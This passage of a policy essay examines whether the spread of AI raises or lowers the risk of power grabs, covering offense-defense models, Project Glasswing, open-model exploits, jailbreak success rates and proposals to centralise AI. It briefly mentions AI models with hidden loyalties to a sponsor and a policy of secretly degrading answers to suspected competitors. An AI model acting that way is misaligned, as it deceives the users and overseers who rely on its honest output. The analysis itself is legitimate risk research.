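Many states don't adopt military technologies that others have shown to work. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that an adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. A state that lacks the money may look for an ally that already has the technology, while one whose organisation can't change may fail to use what it has bought.

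Horowitz tests this on aircraft carriers, battle fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. An aircraft carrier is expensive, and a navy has to reorganise itself around it. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a militant group may still have to change its structure to use it. Horowitz measured a group's flexibility by its age, assuming older groups are more rigid. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, object that size would be a better measure. The dispute matters for AI because it shows how hard it is to predict which organisations will manage to change.

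Lack of money will stop few governments from having a downloaded model, but lack of organisation may stop many from using it well. A ministry that keeps its records on paper can't give them to a model. Officials who expect AI to replace them have good reason to explain their work badly. A president who keeps the army divided for fear of a coup will find it harder to introduce a new system across the whole army.

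Rulers will probably adopt some uses of AI sooner than others. Facial recognition spread quickly because police could buy it as a finished product and use it without changing much about how they worked. Automating a ministry costs less than building a robot army but requires far more reorganisation than installing cameras. Robot forces need both a lot of money and extensive reorganisation, so they should come last in most mid-sized states.

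The theory may eventually stop fitting AI, because a sufficiently capable model could plan the reorganisation and do the work of the staff that a government lacks. Aircraft carriers gave navies no such help in learning to use them. If AI becomes that capable, the obstacles that now protect people from badly organised governments could disappear quite quickly.

### What the frontier powers might do about it

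A frontier power might be able to prevent, reverse or assist a power grab in a mid-sized state. If so, how AI is distributed within that state could matter less than what the US or Chinese government wants.

Either could try to deter a would-be ruler by threatening sanctions, or by cutting off chips and access to closed models. This would work best on someone who needed a steady supply of both, and less well on a president who already had the chips and a downloaded model. Backsliding is particularly hard to deter, because a leader who weakens one court this year and one newspaper the next never gives foreign governments an obvious moment to act.

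A frontier power could also intervene directly. 80,000 Hours warns that a country with a strong lead in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once, then disable them or use them for a coup. A president who replaced soldiers with robots would have less reason to fear that the army would refuse to fire on a crowd, but any state that could hack the robots could disable them or turn them against the government. Forethought adds that weapons designed by the same AI may share the same weaknesses, so several states that relied on one downloaded model could be vulnerable to the same attack.

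Countries probably can't rely on foreign powers to protect their democracies. Feldstein and Kot say democratic governments have responded inconsistently to spyware abuses, and several of these governments have bought spyware themselves. A frontier power may also prefer a friendly autocrat to the uncertain result of an election.

In that case, it could sponsor the power grab by giving a president or a faction AI that isn't available to the public, removing the months of lag that would otherwise have limited them. Sales of surveillance tools offer weaker precedents. Of the 74 governments in Feldstein and Kot's inventory, 56 bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it, and Israel licenses such exports. In their study of surveillance AI, Beraja and colleagues raise the possibility that China subsidises sales to autocracies as part of its foreign policy, but they didn't have the data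 to test this.

A ruler who accepted such help would also take a risk, because the AI could be secretly loyal to the sponsor. The sponsoring government could then remove the ruler at any time, even if the country's own citizens could not. Controlling one mid-sized state would not bring the sponsor close to dominating the world, but having thirty client rulers who all depended on its AI would bring it considerably closer.

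## Whether defenders get stronger AI before attackers do

A president or faction that relies on downloaded AI gets each new ability months after the leading companies do. The people it might target can use those months to prepare. AISI tracks this lag for hacking abilities, partly so that defenders know how long they have before attackers get today's best abilities without the safeguards.

This preparation window is currently about half a year for hacking. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can build and install defences, and on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more once both have it. Defenders also have to get the stronger AI first, which is far from certain when the attacker is a government.

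### Preparing for the spread instead of preventing it

Governments could try to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into those models. The policy researcher Helen Toner replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this approach would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom.

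Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Very few organisations can afford to build the best model in the world, so a government can keep track of them. But the cost of a model that can help a novice hack a power grid falls every year, so the government would have to watch more and more people. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that, although uranium is a physical bottleneck, real nuclear controls took an inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

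Toner would instead treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Power companies could learn what attacks to expect, software firms could build the newest models' skills into defensive tools, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures need no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued for adaptation alongside limits on what AI can do.

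Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread a little, for instance by keeping new models private for some months. They can also test for early signs of a dangerous ability, so that preparation starts before the ability fully develops.

Giving defenders stronger AI first may still fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. A new technique might also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no head start.

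Toner's argument about hackers and terrorists also applies to some tools of political control. Reading a whole country's messages takes a fixed level of AI ability, and every government will eventually be able to afford AI that capable. A parliament can't prevent that, but it can decide in advance when the police may use AI to read people's messages.

### When the window is long enough

Suppose the most advanced AI models gain a dangerous ability today, and anyone can download a model with that ability six months from now. If defenders need two months to build a defence and another eight to install it, they will be exposed for four months. They could avoid this by slowing the spread by four months, or by foreseeing the ability four months ahead and starting work then.

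Once attackers and defenders both have the AI, the outcome depends on which of them it helps more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their model of hacking, a system has N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so as long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of usable flaws is

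S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose that there are 100 flaws and both sides put in the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Defenders benefit later, once they have found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern for invasions. When both armies are small, the defender leaves gaps along the border, and growth on both sides at first helps the attacker exploit them. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

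Better AI has the same effect as more effort, so spreading it to everyone could make hacking easier for a while and then harder. A head start helps the defender in both periods. If the defender's AI finds 70 of 100 flaws while the attacker's older model finds only 30, the attacker can use 9 flaws, compared with 21 if both had the same model.

The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic for software that changes every week. Most importantly, it assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to fix the flaw, and then everyone has to install the fix.

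### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, instead of releasing the model to the public. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

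The defenders found flaws very quickly. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

Fixing the flaws was much slower where volunteers maintain the software. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched only 75. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, so 75 probably understates how fast the maintainers worked. But companies that could fix their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model, so the quality of the AI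 was not the main thing holding defenders back.

Suppose each side in the model finds 90 of the 100 flaws. If the defender fixes all 90, the attacker can use 9. If the defender has fixed only 14% of them, the share that maintainers had patched by May, the attacker can use about 79.

The defenders' head start also ended sooner than Anthropic had expected. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. It predicted that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of defenders would probably need access to the best tools. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The partners who joined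 in June therefore had less than three months before anybody could download a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

Blanco cites Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence that the defenders were ready, because a month is short and victims often can't tell which AI an intruder used.

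### When a fix reveals the flaw

Software makers often publish the code of a fix before the updated program reaches users. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who are still waiting for the update. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that Mythos Preview could do it for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Mythos Preview also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to Windows, whose source code isn't public.

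By October, an open model could do the same to Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 attacked the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six. If a user simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

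The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including experiments and a realistic test environment, so a beginner couldn't have done the same by just typing in a request. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never broke in. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

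Still, their result shows how finding flaws first can backfire. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender benefits when both sides find the same flaw. Here the attacker learns of the flaw from the defender's published fix and can exploit it until users receive the update. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), but that doesn't help if the fix itself reveals the flaw.

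Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next weekly release, a fix published at a random time would wait more than two days about 70% of the time. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This requires no extra AI capability, and it would help even a defender whose model is no better than the attacker's.

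### The weaknesses in cryptography

Some defences, such as cryptography, take much longer to replace than a browser. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

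The two companies explain that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". Both had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If a downloadable model could find the same weaknesses half a year after the announcement, it would do so in June 2027, at the end of the companies' schedule. Most banks, hospitals and governments have fewer engineers and will presumably take longer.

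Nobody outside the companies can estimate this window well, because the companies haven't said how capable a model needs to be to find the weaknesses, or exactly when they found them. Rivals also now know that there are weaknesses to find, which can save them a lot of searching. But saying nothing would have left other defenders with no reason to hurry. The public had already heard enough to worry. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the statement.

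New cryptography can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If the weaknesses turn out to let an attacker read encrypted messages, a security service that stored an opposition party's traffic in 2026 could read it years later, no matter how quickly the party changed its software.

### Courts, parliaments and journalists as defenders

When someone tries to seize power, the defenders include courts, legislatures, journalists and opposition parties. Evidence about their access to AI is much thinner than evidence about hacking.

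Project Glasswing gave software companies a head start, but Anthropic named no parliament or newspaper among the organisations it included. The named launch partners were technology companies, a bank and a software foundation, and when Anthropic expanded the scheme it listed industries such as power, water and hardware. That makes sense for a project about securing software, but it also means that one company decided which organisations needed protecting first.

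Political defenders still benefit indirectly. Apple and Google make the software on most of the world's phones, and spyware works by exploiting flaws in it. Once they fix a flaw, it no longer exposes an opposition leader, no matter who found it. The lesson from cybersecurity applies directly here because the political attack is a hack.

In ordinary times, journalists and politicians can also pay for a closed model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a commercial model available to hundreds of millions of people. If the president of a mid-sized state uses a downloaded model so that no developer can refuse a request, the opposition may be able to pay for a closed model that is half a year more advanced.

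That could make some kinds of scrutiny very cheap. At the 0.04 cents a question that GPT-5.6 Luna cost in the earlier example, a newspaper could check 100,000 government contracts for signs of corruption for about $40. But a better model doesn't help much if the newspaper can't get the contracts. Beraja and colleagues relied on such records to study Chinese police purchases, and a government that wants to avoid scrutiny can stop publishing them.

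Garfinkel and Dafoe's more hopeful result, that defenders win once both sides have invested enough, probably doesn't carry over to politics. It requires that defenders can cover every point of attack and that covering a point stops attacks there. Unlike a software fix, which stops attacks on the flaw it removes, a court ruling stops a president only if officials obey it. AI could help lawyers find every gap in a constitution, but a legislature would need the votes to close them, and the president's party may hold the majority.

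### When the attacker controls the defences

A government that wants to keep power can decide how much computing the courts and parliament may buy, what records they can see, and sometimes which AI they can use. The events of June 2026 show how quickly a government can withdraw access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on June 12 to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it disabled both models for all customers to comply. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it, which Anthropic understood to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

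The government lifted the controls 18 days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but only for government-approved organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

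Nothing in these reports suggests that the government meant to weaken its critics, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. But a president who wanted to weaken critics could use a similar order during a constitutional crisis, when 18 days might be long enough to matter. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises this kind of review because its standards are unknown and its legal authority is contested. Those problems would also make an abuse hard to recognise. And because the order targeted foreigners, a decision in Washington could deprive the opposition in a mid-sized state of its better AI.

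Governments may also get the head start. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the two companies took their cryptographic findings to that government first. Reporting a weakness to the authorities makes sense when the attacker is a criminal or a foreign state, but a government that learns of a flaw early can keep it and use it against people at home instead of fixing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that national governments are believed to stockpile undisclosed software flaws for future attacks.

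In a country where everyone relies on downloaded models, the president and the opposition get each new model on the same day, so neither has a head start, but nobody can switch off the opposition's copy. The release of GLM-5.3 left software companies less time to prepare, but it also gave newspapers a model that no government can withdraw, even if the newspapers have few chips to run it on.

Political defenders therefore have to do most of their preparation before a crisis, while they still control some of the defences. A parliament could buy its own computers, hire technical staff and require independent logs of what government AI does. It can get some warning by watching the leading AI companies, since one of them will presumably have AI able to run a ministry before a president can download it. But if these measures take two years to pass and put into practice, and a president can download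 the AI six months after it first exists, parliament has to start 18 months before it exists.

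## Whether more capable actors lower or raise the risk of power concentration

Each additional state, firm or faction that can run capable AI might seize power, but it might also stop another actor from doing so. For example, a parliament that prepares early enough might stop its own president from using AI to stay in power. But as AI spreads, more parliaments will need to prepare before their presidents can do this, and some will start late.

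### Adding up the chances

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these actors would have to restrain one another. Suppose that N actors have AI good enough to help them seize power, and that each has a chance p of succeeding in any given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor has a 1% chance per year of a successful power grab, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% with five actors and about 39% with fifty. To keep it at 5% with fifty actors, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 0.1%, a tenth of its original level.

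People who hold the dilution view expect p to fall because capable actors check one another. People who hold the multiplication view may agree that p falls, but they don't think it falls far enough.

To see how much checking would be needed, suppose each actor after the first five has a small, independent chance of stopping any given attempt by another actor to seize power. The table shows the yearly chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

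| Chance that each extra actor stops an attempt | 5 actors | 20 actors | 50 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 32% |
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 5% | Under 1% |

If each newcomer has a 5% chance of stopping an attempt, twenty actors are more dangerous than five, fifty are about as safe as five, and a hundred are much safer. This pattern resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for software flaws, where more effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. If each newcomer has only a 1% chance, a hundred actors are still far more dangerous than five.

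The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the new actors could stop a power grab. A president on another continent can do little about a coup in a mid-sized state, while a court, an opposition party or a rival ministry in the same country might do a lot. Spreading AI from five governments to fifty mostly adds people who could attempt a power grab at home, whereas spreading it from a government to the rest of the country mostly adds people who could resist one. Publishing a model's weights spreads AI in both ways, and the balance between the two effects presumably differs from country to country.

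### Many local dictatorships or one world regime

A general who captures one country does much less harm than a group that controls the world, but the formula treats both as equally bad. People can flee a dictatorship in one country, and foreign governments can help its opponents. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole global ruler would face no external threats, and that a government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died.

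Wide access to AI could make local dictatorships more common and a world regime less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has these effects:

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 5 | 50 |
| Expected new local dictatorships per year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a world regime per year | 0.5% | 0.1% |

To compare the two, we have to decide how many local dictatorships, W, would be as bad as one world regime. The expected harm per year, counted in local dictatorships, is then the expected number of local dictatorships plus W times the chance of a world regime.

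| W | Harm with narrow access | Harm with wide access | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Narrow |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.70 | Wide |
| 2,000 | 10.05 | 2.50 | Wide |

The ranking changes when W is about 110. The world has roughly 200 countries, so someone who cares only about how many of them live under a dictator might set W at 200. Someone who also expects a world regime to last ten times as long would set it at 2,000.

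There are also reasons to prefer fewer capable actors. 80,000 Hours grants that war between great powers would end if one country held all the power, and that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to silence critics. It doesn't find the second point very convincing, since such rulers could still act out of spite or fanaticism.

But a high W favours wide access only if wide access makes a world regime sufficiently less likely. If wide access reduced the chance of a world regime only from 0.5% to 0.4%, W would have to exceed 450 for wide access to be better. If wide access raised that chance, narrow access would be better at every value of W.

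The comparison uses the expected number of local dictatorships because the chance of at least one can be misleading. Suppose fifty rulers download the same model and their plans depend on the same trick, which works for all of them or for none. The chance of at least one success is then 1% a year, compared with 39% if their chances were independent. But if the trick works, there are fifty new dictatorships that year, so the expected number is 0.5 a year in both cases.

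### The case for spreading AI

Microsoft's open letter from July 2026 argues for open weights mostly on market grounds. It says open models create competition among developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They also let customers keep control of their data and avoid getting locked into one supplier. The letter calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure" because someone could breach or misuse them in ways that outsiders can't detect.

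That last argument applies to power grabs too, since having several suppliers limits the damage from one hidden loyalty or one government order.

But competition between suppliers doesn't by itself restrain their customers. When ten companies compete to offer the best model for reading documents, they also make it cheaper for a security service to read people's messages. The letter concedes that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

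Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed this three days after the letter appeared. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, so that nobody has to assume in advance whether they would help attackers more. He did not call for a ban on open weights.

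*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains how some of the signatories would benefit. Nvidia gets more customers for its chips when more people run their own models. Replit, which builds services on other companies' models, gets cheaper and more adaptable ones. OpenAI sells closed models but may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Anthropic has opposing interests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it was the only frontier company that declined to sign, and it was heading towards a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars.

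Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes the more political argument that hoping for an absolute power to provide for everyone benevolently has not led to safe or good outcomes. Meta also has a commercial interest, and it still keeps its own best model closed.

#### More people to find mistakes

Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that AI becomes safer when more people can find and correct mistakes. (Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter.) Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge accepted ideas. But only a few private companies now decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what everyone else may see.

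Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly make its AI's answers worse when a customer seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers criticised the company for not telling users, and it reversed the policy. Konwinski worries less that the decision was bad than that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make it. He thinks many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but that good intentions can't replace a system of government.

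He favours openness within limits. He proposes a shared research organisation with public and charitable funding, enough chips to work near the frontier, and access to the best models. In the model of many actors, this is a particularly attractive way to spread AI, because university researchers have no army with which to attempt a power grab but might stop someone else's by examining a model for hidden loyalties.

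Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded organisation of this kind couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. He draws hope from the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed its basic technology so that anyone could build on it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, gives a reason to doubt that AI will follow this path. Computers became smaller and more widely distributed from the 1970s onwards, while AI systems are getting bigger and moving into larger data centres. Small companies could join the internet on the same terms as large ones, but downloading a model doesn't give them the data centres that large companies have.

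#### Defence as a condition

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) supports spreading power but thinks it will work only if people also make defence easier. The name refers to accelerating technologies that are decentralised, democratic and defensive. His examples include air filters that slow a pandemic, open-source vaccines, and tools that let people share health data without revealing whose it is. Buterin has a stake in decentralised technology because he created Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network designed to run without a central authority.

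He argues that decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects everyone to fight everyone until the strongest take over. Spreading AI without improving defence may prevent a dictatorship by the group people fear today, but it leaves a constant risk that someone will cause a catastrophe, or that someone will offer protection from one and then stay in power permanently.

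Buterin is equally critical of people who want strong defences under central control, because the centre can itself be the source of danger. He notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, yet governments would probably exempt their own militaries from any safety rules.

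The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time to build all these defences. Fifty years might be enough, but very capable AI could arrive in three. Better defences against viruses and hackers also do little to stop a president who already commands the police. His argument therefore supports the dilution view more strongly when the person seeking power is an outsider who has to attack than when it is an official who can give orders.

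### The case that more actors mean more danger

As AI spreads to more actors, better AI can also raise each actor's chance of success. In the earlier example, replacing most members of a 40-person plot with AI greatly improved its chance of staying secret. 80,000 Hours expects that a small group could eventually take over a government with no human helpers. If so, p would rise along with N.

AI could also help small groups of defenders. An electoral commission, for example, could use it to check every polling station's results. Plotters also need soldiers until robots can replace them, so the argument that AI lets smaller coalitions seize power is stronger for the later stages of AI development than for the next few years.

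The spread of advanced AI also changes which governments have it. 80,000 Hours observes that mature democracies almost never have coups and only rarely turn into dictatorships. Some leading AI companies are based in the United States, which has long-established courts and elections, but a published model also reaches countries where a president can dismiss judges. For example, if five actors each have a 0.2% chance of seizing power in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. Adding 45 actors in more weakly governed countries, each with a 2% chance, would raise it to about 60%.

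This calculation overstates the effect of AI, because weakly governed countries had coups and autocrats before advanced AI was available. If each of those 45 actors would have had a 2% chance of success without AI, and AI raised it to 2.2%, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise only from about 60% to 63%. The added risk depends on how much AI changes each actor's chance, and many of these governments may be too badly organised to use it well.

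#### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a more general reason to worry about the spread of powerful technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, at least by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a drawn ball back.

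His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists didn't know that before they investigated. If bombs had been easy to make, a few people among millions would have used them, and cities could not have survived.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

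- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He calls this small destructive group the apocalyptic residual. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

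Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people might not help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from an "easy nukes" technology by perhaps 5% or 10%. We don't know whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four factors of ten. Halving the group helps only if the number needed lies between half the group's original size and its full size. That interval is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is about 7.5% of the range.

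If each actor in the model of power grabs has a 1% chance of success per year, reducing the number of actors from fifty to twenty-five cuts the yearly chance that at least one succeeds from 39% to 22%. With a thousand actors, at least one success is almost certain, and halving their number still leaves the chance above 99%. Once a dangerous ability is common enough, taking it away from half of those who have it therefore achieves very little. This is a good reason to act before an ability spreads widely, or to make it less useful to everyone who has it.

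The argument applies less well to power grabs than to mass destruction. One person can destroy a city without anyone else's agreement, but a ruler needs people or machines to keep obeying for years. Would-be rulers also usually want to survive, so the threat of prison or a counter-coup can deter them, while Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would accept almost any harm to themselves. Peer checking can therefore reduce p much more for a would-be dictator than for someone who only wants to destroy.

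Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and he warns against relying too much on governance to solve the problem.

#### A cure that concentrates power

Bostrom's solution could make a power grab easier. He says governments could protect the world against easy nukes only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. He describes a possible system in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

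The system would also have to exist before the dangerous invention, because there might be only hours or days of warning. Governments could build it and leave most of it switched off, but a president planning a power grab would then only need to switch it on. Bostrom acknowledges that even a system left mostly off could make oppression more likely.

Dealing with some dangers would also require a global institution that could force every state to comply. Bostrom says a single superpower would suffice for his argument if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He recognises that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end for good. He leaves open whether the benefits of such strong control outweigh the dangers. Microsoft's letter also uses the phrase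 "single point of failure" about closed AI models.

Someone who accepts his hypothesis could fear the spread of AI and still oppose his solution. Universal surveillance might prevent mass murder by small groups, but it would make local dictatorships more secure and a world regime easier to run.

### Centralising AI to stop the spread

A less extreme response would be to develop the most advanced AI in a single place that is easier to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The proposal would replace the competing Western companies with one project, probably under close US government supervision.

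A single project might protect its model weights better than several would, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and could use the government's best security experts. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might try harder and sooner to break in. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal but more tempting, and doesn't know which effect would be larger. It is somewhat more confident that centralising would stop less capable thieves than that it would stop China.

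The cost is that a single project would have no Western rival to check it. Forethought gives several reasons why this could make a coup in the United States more likely:

- Competing companies have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it, and they would be gone.
- Companies that compete have to sell their best AI, while a single project could keep it for itself.
- The project and the government would become more closely linked, partly because one president can pay much more attention to one project than to five.

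In the model, if merging doesn't prevent theft, combining five projects that each have a 1% yearly chance of seizing power is worthwhile only if the merged project's chance stays below about 5%. If merging does prevent some theft, the limit could be somewhat higher. Suppose a theft would let fifty actors attempt to seize power, with a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. If merging cut the chance of such a theft from 30% to 20%, it would be worthwhile as long as the merged project's chance of seizing power stayed below about 9%.

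Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because of the danger of concentrated power, though it is very uncertain. It might change its view if only a single project could be made secure enough, or if the spread of world-ending technology were a much greater danger than power concentration.

The design of a single project could matter more than the decision to have one. Forethought suggests limiting it to basic model training and safety tests, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Laws could also bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. These limits would be easier to remove than competitors, because a powerful project might ignore the rules or persuade the government to change them.

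80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented scenario. An American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese competitors only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, Apex's leaders and those of another AI company can steer almost every major decision through the advice their AI gives. The government created the council because it feared a rival, and Apex gradually captured it without a coup.

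Forethought argues that centralisation isn't inevitable. Training may become so expensive that only a few projects survive, but as long as the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, the market can support at least two. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can work closely with several contractors, as it does in defence.

There are also ways to slow AI down without merging the companies. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

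Buterin, who generally distrusts central control, suggests an emergency mechanism in which large AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any body refused, all the chips would stop working, and there would be no way to authorise one owner's chips without authorising everyone's. The mechanism could reduce the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Letting a single body stop everyone would carry its own danger, but that body couldn't use its veto to favour one owner over another.

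### When rivalry produces one winner

In a world with many capable actors, one could pull ahead, absorb or subdue the others, and end up more powerful than any actor was at the start. The dilution view, that more capable actors lower the risk, holds in the long run only if the others combine against a leader before it becomes too strong to stop.

Spreading AI to fifty states doesn't prevent domination if most of them stay neutral. Suppose one country controls 35% of the world's economic and military resources, as in the earlier example where others copied its technology after two years. If all the other countries oppose it, they have 65%, nearly twice as much. But if countries with half of that 65% stay neutral, the opposing coalition has only 32.5%, slightly less than the leader.

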